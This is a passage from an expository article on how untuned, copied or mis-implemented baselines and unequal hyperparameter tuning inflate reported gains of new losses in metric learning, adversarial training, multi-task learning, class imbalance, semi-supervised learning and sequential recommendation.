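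The losses gave different results with 128 outputs but similar results with 512. Papers that use ResNet50 usually fix the output size at 128, which puts some losses at a disadvantage. The choice of network had a strong effect, but it varied in size from loss to loss, as in the 2019 re-run.

Batch composition also affects performance. Drawing two images per class instead of the usual four consistently improved results, and the average difference between the sampling rules reached 1.5%.

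Roth and colleagues then trained 14 losses under the standard recipe, five runs each, after a small search around each loss's published settings. Recall@1 on CUB200 ranged from 58.5 to 63.1. The triplet loss alone covered almost all of that range, depending on which of four rules they used to pick triplets from a batch.

| Triplet loss, by rule for picking triplets | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
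| At random | 58.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Negatives slightly farther away than the positive | 60.1 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Mostly hard triplets | 61.6 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Negatives spread evenly over all distances | 62.9 | 79.1 | 77.4 |

The formula is the same in all four rows, but the scores on CUB200 differ by up to 4.4 points. A paper that compares a new loss with "the triplet loss" can use any of the four as its baseline. With the best rule, the triplet loss scored 0.2 points below the margin loss, which had the highest score on CUB200.

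The two large studies of 2020 disagree on some rankings. On CUB200, the contrastive loss beat the margin loss by 4.5 points under Musgrave and colleagues' protocol but trailed it by 1.6 points under Roth and colleagues' recipe. The studies used different networks, batch sizes and hyperparameter searches, so a single matched comparison can be wrong about which loss is better for someone who uses another recipe.

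### Losses that work as regularisers

Regularisation is harder to control than the network because a loss can itself regularise. For example, Roth and colleagues noticed that losses do worse on new classes when training squeezes the embeddings into a few directions, since a direction that doesn't help tell the training classes apart may still separate the test classes. They therefore changed the pair and triplet losses to replace the negative, with some probability, with an image of the same class, which pushes two images of one class apart.

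On Cars196 this change raised the contrastive loss from 75.8 to 81.1 and the better of two margin-loss variants from 79.9 to 82.4, narrowing the gap between them from 4.1 points to 1.3. On SOP, which has seven times as many training images, it moved the margin and triplet losses by 0.2 points or less. A regulariser should have less effect on a larger dataset, which is harder for a network to memorise.

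Regularisation helps up to a point and then starts to prevent the network from learning. In the invented example below, the new loss has the same effect as the old loss plus one extra step of regularisation.

| Regularisation in the shared recipe | Old loss | New loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Light | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| Moderate | 64 | 62 | −2 |
| Strong | 62 | 58 | −4 |

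Researchers who run both losses with no regularisation will find a gain of 3 points in every repetition. They have used the same recipe for both and done nothing dishonest, but the gain disappears when each loss gets the amount of regularisation that suits it, because both then reach 64. Fixing regularisation at a moderate level would be unfair in the opposite direction, so the search has to include it for both losses.

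Three re-evaluations of real losses, from different fields, each gave a simple baseline ordinary regularisation and compared it with more elaborate methods.

### Early stopping in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. For each training image x with label y, an attack searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered image:

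minimise over the network f: Σ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where no pixel changes by more than ε

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation δ, takes several small steps that increase the loss, and cuts δ back to the permitted size ε after each step. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack. TRADES, a 2019 loss that balances the error on ordinary images against the error on attacked ones, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Researchers considered this a substantial improvement over plain PGD training.

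Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust error throughout plain adversarial training. It fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on the training data kept falling. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end, its robust error also rose, from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%.

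Comparing the best checkpoint of TRADES with the last checkpoint of plain training gives TRADES a gain of 8 points. With the best checkpoint of each, on the same network and against the same 20-step attack, plain training had an error of 42.3%, compared with 43.4% reported for TRADES and 44.1% in a new run of TRADES. A slightly stronger attack raised the errors to 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for the new TRADES run, leaving the difference at 1.8 points.

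Rice and colleagues picked these best checkpoints by test error, which understates the error of both methods. To measure this effect, they set aside 1,000 training images and used the error on those to decide when to stop training a smaller network. Its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the best test error. This 0.2-point difference is far too small to explain the result.

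They also tried other regularisers on the smaller network, choosing the best strength for each. At the end of training, robust error was 55.2% with weight decay, 49.1% with mixup and 48.8% with cutout, which masks a random patch of each image. None matched early stopping. Only adding a large set of images labelled by another classifier made a clear difference, reducing the error at the best checkpoint to 40.2%.

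Additional data also changes how much the stopping point matters. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), runs without generated images reached their best checkpoint before epoch 90 of 400. With 20 million generated images, the best model appeared at the end of training and stopping early made little difference. Comparing two losses at their last checkpoints would therefore be misleading without the generated images but nearly harmless with them.

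### Summed losses in multi-task learning

A network that learns several tasks at once has one loss per task, and the simplest way to train it is to minimise their sum. Many papers argue that the tasks then interfere with one another, and propose optimisers that combine the tasks' gradients differently. PCGrad removes the part of one task's gradient that opposes another's. GradDrop randomly masks gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. MGDA looks for a step that lowers every loss at once, while IMTL looks for one at the same angle to every task's gradient. RLW weights the losses randomly at each step.

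Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared all of these with the plain sum. One of their benchmarks was CelebA, about 200,000 portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 50 epochs, using several dropout layers, which switch off random units during training. They chose the weight decay separately for each method from 0, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and picked each run's checkpoint by validation accuracy. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs and the typical time per epoch.

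| Method | Weight decay | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10⁻³ | 90.90 | 287 |
| IMTL | 10⁻³ | 90.93 | 361 |
| PCGrad | 10⁻³ | 90.93 | 10,155 |
| GradDrop | 10⁻⁴ | 90.98 | 300 |
| RLW, Dirichlet weights | 10⁻⁴ | 90.99 | 305 |
| RLW, normal weights | 10⁻⁴ | 90.95 | 303 |
| MGDA | 10⁻⁴ | 90.22 | 703 |

All the methods except MGDA, which does worse, lie within 0.1 points of one another, with confidence intervals of about the same width. Results on two smaller vision benchmarks were similar. Earlier papers had found PCGrad better than the plain sum on a reinforcement-learning benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns 10 or 50 tasks. The difference was no longer significant after Kurin and colleagues enlarged the memory of past experience, penalised large weights and changed how the rewards are scaled. On 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain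 sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

A possible reason is that the special methods already regularise. The weight decay column shows that four of the six did best with a tenth of the weight decay that the plain sum needed. A second experiment on CelebA removed dropout and weight decay from every method. The plain sum began to overfit before the special methods, which behaved much as the plain sum does with some weight decay. The plain sum's best checkpoint was still about as good as theirs, so stopping earlier was enough to close the gap.

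MGDA can stop while the summed loss is still falling, which has a similar effect to early stopping. It stops wherever some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. Suppose a shared parameter has a gradient of 1 for the first task and −3 for the second. The sum is −2, so plain training increases the parameter, which helps the second task more than it hurts the first. MGDA stops here because ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = 0, and no step lowers both losses.

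When Kurin and colleagues replaced GradDrop's rule with random masking that ignores the signs of the gradients, accuracy on CelebA was practically the same. This suggests that GradDrop works because of the noise it adds rather than because it resolves conflicts between tasks.

The evidence is limited because the grid searches were small and three runs per method on CelebA are too few to distinguish methods that differ by less than about 0.1 points. Kurin and colleagues offer regularisation as a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may fail on benchmarks they did not test.

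### Standard training under class imbalance

In many datasets some classes are much rarer than others, and researchers have proposed losses that put more emphasis on the rare ones. Some reweight examples by class frequency. The focal loss reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies well, and LDAM uses a wider margin for rare classes. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) asked how much these losses help once the rest of the training setup suits imbalanced data.

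Training recipes developed on balanced data often don't carry over to imbalanced data. On balanced CIFAR-100, a larger ResNet was always better, but on an imbalanced version, accuracy on the rare classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then fell. Across a range of architectures, the correlation between accuracy on the two versions was only 0.14. Small batches helped much more under imbalance, and the best augmentation policy was different. A baseline trained with the usual balanced-data recipe is therefore weaker than it could be, so any method that reduces overfitting has room to improve on it.

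The improved recipe used small batches, strong augmentation, a running average of the network's weights and label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with 1 − ε + ε/K, where K is the number of classes, and gives every other class a target of ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so pushing the network's confidence towards 100% does not lower the loss. Label smoothing strictly changes the loss, but papers usually count it as part of the recipe. Researchers running a matched comparison have to decide whether it belongs to the loss or the recipe and treat every method accordingly.

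Each method was then trained with this recipe on imbalanced data, using five seeds, and scored on balanced test sets. The most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest in the first three columns below, and ten times as many in the last.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (SwinV2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 84.9 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 53.4 |
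| Reweighting | 81.8 | 42.1 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 47.1 | 74.9 | 53.5 |
| LDAM with late reweighting | 84.9 | 47.2 | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| M2m (turns common-class images into rare-class ones) | 84.5 | 47.1 | 78.3 | 54.3 |
| MiSLAS (two-stage training) | 85.1 | 47.3 | 78.1 | 54.1 |

Plain cross-entropy scores highest on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. It is 0.2 points below the best loss on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points below it on Tiny-ImageNet. The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.5. Reweighting, the simplest of the specialised losses, scores 7 points lower than plain cross-entropy on CINIC-10.

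The special methods can still help. The highest scores in the study come from combining M2m with an additional self-supervised loss and an optimiser that widens the margin around rare examples, which beats plain cross-entropy by 0.6 to 1.6 points on these four benchmarks. The shared recipe may put some methods at a disadvantage. MiSLAS, for example, already includes mixup and label smoothing, so adding strong augmentation and more smoothing may regularise it too much. The table shows what each method adds to this recipe, and some might do better with a recipe of their own.

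With a ratio of 50 to 1 on CIFAR-10, plain cross-entropy (84.2), reweighting and LDAM all scored lower than with 100 to 1, which is odd because 50 to 1 should be easier. The true uncertainty may be larger than the standard errors.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute the results to overfitting. They measured how tightly the network packs its internal features for the training images of each rare class, relative to the distance between classes. Tight packing suggests that the network has memorised the class's few examples. They write that packing is tightest in plain training, but their table gives 0.42 for plain training and 0.38 for reweighting, and lower values mean tighter packing. The table does support their broader claim that methods with looser packing are more accurate, though it covers only five methods.

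### Starting weights

Pretrained weights are also part of the training setup, and a comparison can be badly misleading if only one side gets them. Something like this seems to have happened in medical signal processing. BIOT and CBraMod are networks pretrained on large collections of brain-wave recordings (EEG). In 2026, Dani and Liebe proposed adapting such a network to a new dataset by training its last block a little further, without labels, with its original pretraining loss. To measure the benefit, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's output with and without this extra training.

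On CHB-MIT, a seizure-detection dataset, they reported that ROC-AUC rose from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random seizure recording above a random seizure-free one, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, found two problems in the released code. The adaptation step loads the pretrained weights only if the user sets an option that none of the supplied files sets. By default, the code therefore compares a pretrained network without adaptation to a randomly initialised one with it. The CBraMod probe also reads its input from a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout still on. Correcting these problems one after the other gave the following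 gains from adaptation, in ROC-AUC points.

| Set-up | BIOT | CBraMod |
|---|---|---|
| As reported by Dani and Liebe | +36.2 | +29.5 |
| Re-run, adaptation from random weights | +38.1 | +21.5 |
| Re-run, both sides pretrained | +0.5 | +8.7 |
| Re-run, both pretrained, probe on the encoder's output without dropout | −0.6 | +0.01 |

The CBraMod baseline rose from 65 to 92 when the probe used the right layer, so adaptation had almost nothing left to improve. BIOT's baseline stayed near chance, at 55.

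Surprisingly, BIOT scored more than 30 points higher with random weights than with pretrained ones. The test set contained only two patients, and the random features happened to suit both, scoring 97 and 86 against 41 and 64 for the pretrained features. The advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal rotated the test set through five groups of patients.

They then gave the probes on both sides the same search, with 30 settings and up to 500 epochs each, and repeated the comparison on a second seizure dataset. Across 18 related comparisons, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. An equivalence test showed that any effect was smaller than 3 points in either direction in 12 of them, and was inconclusive in the other six.

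Johny and Sankoorikal chose the corrected probe after seeing earlier results, and no configuration they tried reproduced the whole original table. The errors in the released code are therefore a likely but unproven explanation of the published gains. The evidence that adaptation adds little in these settings doesn't depend on that explanation, because it comes from new runs in which both sides started from the same weights.

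## Baselines that are copied, mis-implemented or left untuned

In the brain-wave experiments, one baseline scored 65 when it could have scored 92, because its probe read the wrong layer. Such an error does more harm in a widely cited paper, because later papers copy the score and each reports a large gain over it.

### How the contrastive loss came to score 26.4

Metric-learning papers repeatedly cited very low scores for the contrastive and triplet losses, such as 26.4% for the contrastive loss on CUB200. Musgrave and colleagues write that some of these scores "seem to originate" in the 2016 paper on the lifted structure loss, which implemented both older losses for comparison.

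The baseline implementation used to evaluate the lifted structure loss drew N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images. A batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, of which this implementation uses 16. Each image can be an anchor with 3 positives and 28 negatives, so the batch also contains 32 × 3 × 28 = 2,688 triplets, of which it uses about 10. The network computes all 32 embeddings anyway, so using more pairs would have added little computation. The lifted structure loss uses all the negative pairs, so part of its lead probably came from using more pairs rather than from its formula.

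The triplet margin was 1, whereas the best value is usually around 0.1. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.5 from the anchor and the negative at 0.9. With a margin of 0.1 the loss is zero, because the negative is already farther away by 0.4. With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.5 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.6, so the network keeps training on a triplet that is already well separated. A margin of 1 requires a gap equal to half the range of possible distances.

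Comparing the 26.4 with a pretrained network's score before fine-tuning would have raised doubts about it. Even GoogleNet, the weakest of the usual pretrained networks, starts at 41.1. The two figures may come from different embedding sizes, but a loss that appears to leave a network 15 points below its starting point has probably been implemented badly. In the 2020 re-run, the contrastive loss raised BN-Inception from 50.5 to 59.7 with 128 outputs.

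Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper takes no computing time and keeps the new table consistent with older ones. Re-running the old loss can shrink the new loss's gain, if the old loss does much better than reported. A copied score looks better established as more papers repeat it, although every copy comes from the same implementation.

### A thousand trials for the supervised baseline

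Researchers can also weaken a baseline they run themselves by putting less effort into it than into their own method. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, measured the effect of making the effort equal.

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The methods in the study all do this by adding a term to the loss, so the natural baseline is the same network trained on the labelled images alone. The Π-Model, for example, passes each unlabelled image through the network twice, with different random augmentation or dropout, and penalises disagreement:

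L = (supervised loss on labelled images) + w × (average distance between the two outputs on unlabelled images)

Mean Teacher replaces one of the two outputs with the output of a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's past weights. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the tiny change to an image that would alter the output most, and penalises the resulting change in output. Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions, and pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as labels.

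The standard semi-supervised benchmarks keep the labels of 4,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and treat the rest as unlabelled. Earlier papers ran the supervised baseline carelessly or left it out. Two of them reported baseline errors of 34.85% and 20.66% on CIFAR-10, ostensibly with the same network.

Oliver and colleagues used the same network for every method, a Wide ResNet, because it was in common use and had not been designed around a particular semi-supervised method. They gave every method, including the supervised baseline, 1,000 trials of automated search. They then replaced the odd settings that such searches produce with simpler shared ones that did about as well, so that only the learning rate, the weight w and each method's own settings differed. The table gives the test errors.

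| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels (%) | SVHN, 1,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-Model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

Every method still beats the baseline, and three of them more than halve its error on SVHN, but most of the gains are smaller than the published ones. The next table compares the two sets of gains on CIFAR-10.

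| Result | Labelled only (%) | With unlabelled images (%) | Fall in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model, published 2017 | 34.85 | 12.36 | 22.5 |
| Π-Model, published 2016 | 13.60 | 11.29 | 2.3 |
| Π-Model, re-run | 20.26 | 16.37 | 3.9 |
| Mean Teacher, published | 20.66 | 12.31 | 8.4 |
| Mean Teacher, re-run | 20.26 | 15.87 | 4.4 |

The Π-Model's largest published reduction in error is 18.6 points smaller in the re-run. The better baseline accounts for 14.6 of these points, and the Π-Model's higher error than in its own paper accounts for the other 4.0. Oliver and colleagues warn against reading their error rates as corrections of the published ones, because their network and training differ from earlier work. A Wide ResNet trained with Adam may not show the Π-Model at its best, but the re-run measures how much the extra loss term adds when the baseline and the Π-Model get the same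 network and the same hyperparameter search.

They then asked how well a purely supervised model could do. After extensive experimentation they chose a large Shake-Shake network, which regularises itself by mixing its parallel branches at random, and trained it with random crops, flips and cutout. Using only the 4,000 labelled images, it reached an error of 13.4%, averaged over five runs, almost as low as the best semi-supervised result on the smaller Wide ResNet. They call a comparison across the two networks unfair and present their result as a warning. A new semi-supervised loss tested on a Shake-Shake network could beat every older result on a smaller network without learning anything from the unlabelled images.

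Most papers also left out transfer learning, the usual remedy for scarce labels. Oliver and colleagues trained their Wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labelled images. Without extra tuning, its error was 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method achieved on that network. Because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many kinds of object, Oliver and colleagues repeated the experiment without the 252 most similar ImageNet classes and got 12.91%. The approach produced no convincing result on SVHN, so this baseline depends on having a labelled dataset that resembles the target.

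These benchmarks also favour the methods because the unlabelled images always come from the same classes as the labelled ones. In another experiment, the network had to distinguish six animals, while the unlabelled images came from four classes, some of them not animals. When the labelled and unlabelled classes overlapped little, adding the unlabelled images could give a higher error than using none, though Oliver and colleagues did not retune the settings for this test. On SVHN, more unlabelled data helped only up to about 80,000 images. All the tuning relied on the benchmarks' large labelled validation sets, which few real users would have (a later section covers how much this matters).

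### BERT4Rec and SASRec

In these cases, part of the gains credited to a new loss came from elsewhere. But in recommendation research, an architecture received credit for a gain that came from its loss.

A sequential recommender predicts the next item a user will watch or buy from the items they chose before. SASRec (2018) and BERT4Rec (2019) both use transformers. SASRec reads the list of past items from left to right and predicts each next item, while BERT4Rec hides random items and predicts them from the items on both sides. The BERT4Rec paper reported that BERT4Rec beat SASRec by 5% to 14% on four datasets and attributed this to reading in both directions.

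The score was NDCG@10. If the item the user chose appears at rank r in the model's list, the score is 1/log₂(1 + r) for the first ten ranks and zero after that. Rank 1 gives 1 and rank 3 gives 0.5.

The two models also used different losses. Let s(i) be the model's raw score for item i, y the right item, and σ the function that squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. SASRec draws one wrong item j at random and uses binary cross-entropy, while BERT4Rec uses cross-entropy over the whole catalogue:

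SASRec: L = −ln σ(s(y)) − ln(1 − σ(s(j)))

BERT4Rec: L = −ln [exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(i))], with the sum over all items

The difference matters because the model already ranks most wrong items below the right one. Suppose the right film ranks 50th in a catalogue of 26,744. A randomly drawn wrong film then has a 49 in 26,743 chance of outranking it, or about one in 550. SASRec's loss therefore rarely includes the films that keep the right one out of the top ten, while the full cross-entropy includes them at every step.

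*Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) relates the full cross-entropy to the ranking score NDCG. If the right item y has rank r, then r items, including y, score at least s(y). The sum in the denominator is therefore at least r × exp(s(y)), and the loss is at least ln r. Ignoring the cut-off at ten, NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + r). Since log₂(1 + r) is never larger than r, the loss is also at least −ln NDCG. A loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that the right item ranks first. The binary loss with one wrong item gives no such guarantee.

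Published comparisons of the recommendation models BERT4Rec and SASRec disagreed before anyone isolated the effect of the loss. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2022) collected 134 comparisons from 40 papers. BERT4Rec won 64%, SASRec won 24%, and the rest were ties. Some of the disagreement came from weak versions of BERT4Rec. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, one public implementation scored 0.055 with its default settings, while Petrov and Macdonald's scored 0.156. The original code needed up to 30 times its default training time to reproduce the 2019 results. Petrov and Macdonald concluded that a fully trained BERT4Rec beats SASRec.

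*gSASRec* (2023) then trained each model with both losses. The table gives NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M and on Steam, a dataset of video-game purchases and reviews.

| Dataset | Model | One wrong item, binary loss | All items, cross-entropy | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.131 | 0.169 | +29% |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.123 | 0.161 | +31% |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.0581 | 0.0721 | +24% |
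| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.0513 | 0.0746 | +45% |

Changing the loss raises the score in every row. With the loss held fixed, replacing SASRec with BERT4Rec lowers the score in three of the four cases and raises it by 3.4% in the fourth. The 2019 comparison in effect compared SASRec's left-hand score with BERT4Rec's right-hand score.

Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023), in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, reached the same result on five datasets with shared code. SASRec trained with cross-entropy beat BERT4Rec on four of them, with NDCG@10 of 0.182 against 0.154 on MovieLens-1M and 0.033 against 0.019 on Amazon beauty products, and lost narrowly on Steam. They gave BERT4Rec twice as many epochs, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the gap. Even GRU4Rec, a recurrent network from 2015, matched or beat BERT4Rec's NDCG@10 on the film datasets when trained with cross-entropy.

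The weak SASRec baseline had also made later models look better than they were. Two papers had reported scores of 0.168 and 0.169 for their own models on MovieLens-1M, about 85% above the 0.091 and 0.092 they reported for SASRec. SASRec trained with cross-entropy over 3,000 sampled wrong items scored 0.186. Part of that rise comes from longer input sequences, since the unchanged SASRec scores 0.114 with 50 items of history and 0.134 with 200.

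Xu and colleagues found the same confound in claims for large language models. Researchers had fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters to recommend items using cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and compared them with a SASRec trained on a loss that takes less computation. SASRec trained with cross-entropy beat them by a wide margin, with at most a million parameters. Cross-entropy over millions of products takes too much computation in practice, so Xu and colleagues also built a version that samples the wrong items and scales up their contribution to make up for those left out. It comes close to the full loss with few samples.

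Later work mostly agrees. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders*, improved SASRec step by step to make it a strong baseline for their own method. On beauty products, the share of users whose next item appeared in the top ten rose from 5.48% to 6.33% when they removed items the user already had, then to 8.70% with cross-entropy and 9.73% with augmentation. The change of loss accounted for more than half of the gain. *Faster and Memory-Efficient Training of Sequential Recommendation Models for Large Catalogs* (2025) found the binary loss worse on every dataset tested, though faster per epoch. But *A Redundancy Reduction Approach for Controllable Sequential Recommendations* (2026) reports lower SASRec scores with full cross-entropy than with the binary loss on the business-review dataset Yelp (0.0127 against 0.0146) and on Gowalla, a set of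 location check-ins. Klenitskiy and Vasilev had found that cross-entropy doubled the score on Yelp, though they used the whole dataset where others filter it by date.

Some researchers now train every model with cross-entropy for fairness, as *Break the Optimization Barrier of LLM-Enhanced Recommenders* (2026) does for GRU4Rec, BERT4Rec and SASRec. This avoids comparing models trained with different losses, but it could weaken a baseline on a dataset like that version of Yelp. Trying both losses for each model would be safer.

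In *eSASRec*, Tikhonovich, Spirina and colleagues (2025) used the same transformer layers and loss for both training tasks, and SASRec's task beat BERT4Rec's on all three datasets. They had chosen the shared settings, such as network size and dropout, by tuning a SASRec, which may have helped SASRec's task. They also tested a baseline that recommends the most popular items of the last seven days to every user. It beat the original SASRec on all three datasets, and on MovieLens-20M it also beat their improved version, by 0.167 to 0.156. The test data came from after the training period, when recent popularity is a strong clue.

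### How recent papers treat their baselines

Papers still copy baseline scores, but some now check them. *Efficient Optimization of Hierarchical Identifiers for Generative Recommendation* (2025), which reproduces a recommender called SEATER, takes its baseline scores from the original SEATER paper and re-implements three of the baselines to verify them. This check can catch a wrong score but not a weak configuration, because the new runs keep the original settings and tune only the learning rate, choosing between two values. In *A Systematic Replicability and Comparative Study of BSARec and SASRec*, D'Ercoli, Di Teodoro and Siciliano (2025) instead re-implemented both models in a shared codebase. BSARec, which adds a frequency filter to SASRec, still performed better, but by a smaller margin than originally reported.

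Other papers re-run each baseline with its published settings. *Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions in parallel. Its method, PACS, changes which words of a reference answer the model can see during fine-tuning and when each word enters the loss. The paper does not retune the rival methods, with the stated aim of keeping the training choices from their own papers and changing only the data and the evaluation. It first reproduced four published results of two rivals, LIFT and TRIMS, to within 0.61 points.

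The reproduction used each competing method's original training data, whereas the main comparison uses new data. It therefore confirms that the code is right but doesn't show that the old settings suit the new data. One PACS setting, the number of text lengths it tries per example, was chosen on validation data for this comparison. On a coding workload, PACS took about 15 hours and plain fine-tuning took 73 minutes.

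The PACS paper also includes a comparison at equal computing time, with checkpoints chosen by validation. With 4 GPU-hours, a simpler method that trains on blocks of text from left to right beat PACS on both MATH500 and the coding test HumanEval. With 12 GPU-hours, PACS led by 0.4 points on MATH500 (two of 500 problems) and 2.4 points on HumanEval (four of 164).

A third practice is to use one standard configuration for every method. Shaier (2026) does this in *Excitation*, which changes the optimiser rather than the loss by enlarging the updates to those parts of a network that many inputs in a batch activate. Shaier used common settings from the literature for all methods because exhaustive searches take too much compute for large models, and because the aim was to measure how well the method works "out-of-the-box". Most experiments used three seeds, with the same initial weights and data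 order for the method and its baseline.

Matching the seeds removes some noise but does not make the baseline strong. On CIFAR-10, with a small network that keeps only a tenth of its activations, the method raised the accuracy of plain gradient descent from 41.0% to 46.6%. Adding momentum, a standard option that carries over part of the previous update, raised the baseline to 50.7% and reduced the method's gain from 5.6 points to 1.1. To test whether a higher effective learning rate could explain the gain, Shaier enlarged all updates equally, which gave only a marginal improvement.

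*Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (Gomez, Wang and Tang, 2026) compares a new classification loss with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy reaches 88.85%. That is low for a network trained on all 50,000 images, given that the Shake-Shake network of Oliver and colleagues reached 86.6% with 4,000. The main reason is probably that the network has only four convolutional layers. Gomez and colleagues used the same network for every loss and were not aiming for high accuracy. They wanted to know whether their loss reduces the drop in accuracy on new images that very large batches usually cause.

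With batches of 128 images, the new loss beats cross-entropy by 0.3 points. With batches of 8,192, cross-entropy's accuracy falls to 85.4% and the gap grows to 1.1 points. Each setting was run with five seeds and compared using paired tests, so the difference is unlikely to be noise, but it may be due to the learning rate. One pass through the data takes about 390 updates with the small batches and about 6 with the large ones, so large-batch training usually needs a higher learning rate or more epochs to compensate. The description of the experiment omits the optimiser, learning rate and training length.

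The gradient of the new loss contains a factor 1/τ, where τ is a temperature that the researcher sets. With plain gradient descent, a small τ therefore acts like a larger learning rate, which could help the new loss when the shared rate is too low for large batches. Gomez and colleagues also describe their loss as a form of regularisation, so its gain might shrink in a training recipe with more regularisation. Tuning the learning rate and regularisation separately for each loss at each batch size would show whether the 1.1-point gain remains.

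## How the number of tuning trials changes the result

Comparing two separately tuned losses is still unfair if one gets more tuning trials than the other. The best score from many trials tends to be higher than the best from a few, even when the losses are equally good, and probability theory predicts by how much.

### The best of k trials

In random search, each trial draws its hyperparameters independently of the others. Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of k trials scores v or less only if all k trials do, so the probabilities multiply:

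P(best of k ≤ v) = F(v)^k

If 90% of single trials score 62.6 or less, the best of five trials has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of scoring 62.6 or less, and the best of 50 has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰).

The expected best score weights every possible score v by the probability that it is the highest. With v⁻ for the next lower possible score:

E[best of k] = Σ v × [F(v)^k − F(v⁻)^k]

The table gives the result for a loss whose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2 points.

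| Trials | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

If two losses both have this distribution and one gets 50 trials while the other gets 5, the one with 50 trials scores 2.2 points higher on average. That is almost half of the 5-point gap between the best and worst losses on CUB200 in the study by Musgrave and colleagues.

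The loss with more tuning trials also wins consistently. All 55 trials come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The first loss has 50 of them, so it wins with probability 50/55, or 91%, whatever the shape of the distribution. On three independent datasets, it wins all three comparisons 75% of the time, which would look like solid evidence in a results table.

The formula is exact only for random search, because the trials of Bayesian optimisation are not independent. Real scores also have a ceiling, which the normal distribution lacks. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, describe what happens near it. Close to the best setting, the error rises roughly with the square of the distance from that setting. The settings whose error is at most y then fill an ellipsoid, and its volume gives the probability that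 a random trial lands there:

F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

Here a lower y is better, α is the lowest achievable error, β is the highest error in the region, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, counting only those that affect the result.

Suppose two losses have the same α and a β − α of 6 points, but one has two effective hyperparameters and the other has six. The table shows how far the best trial is expected to be from α, ignoring noise.

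| Effective hyperparameters | After 5 trials | After 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 6 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |

With unlimited tuning, the losses would perform equally well, but with 50 trials each, the loss with six hyperparameters is still 1.3 points behind. Giving each loss the same number of trials therefore favours losses that are easy to tune.

### Better settings and lucky runs

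Some of the gain from extra trials comes from better settings, which anyone can reuse. The rest comes from seeds that happened to work well, and it disappears when the researcher retrains the best configuration with new seeds.

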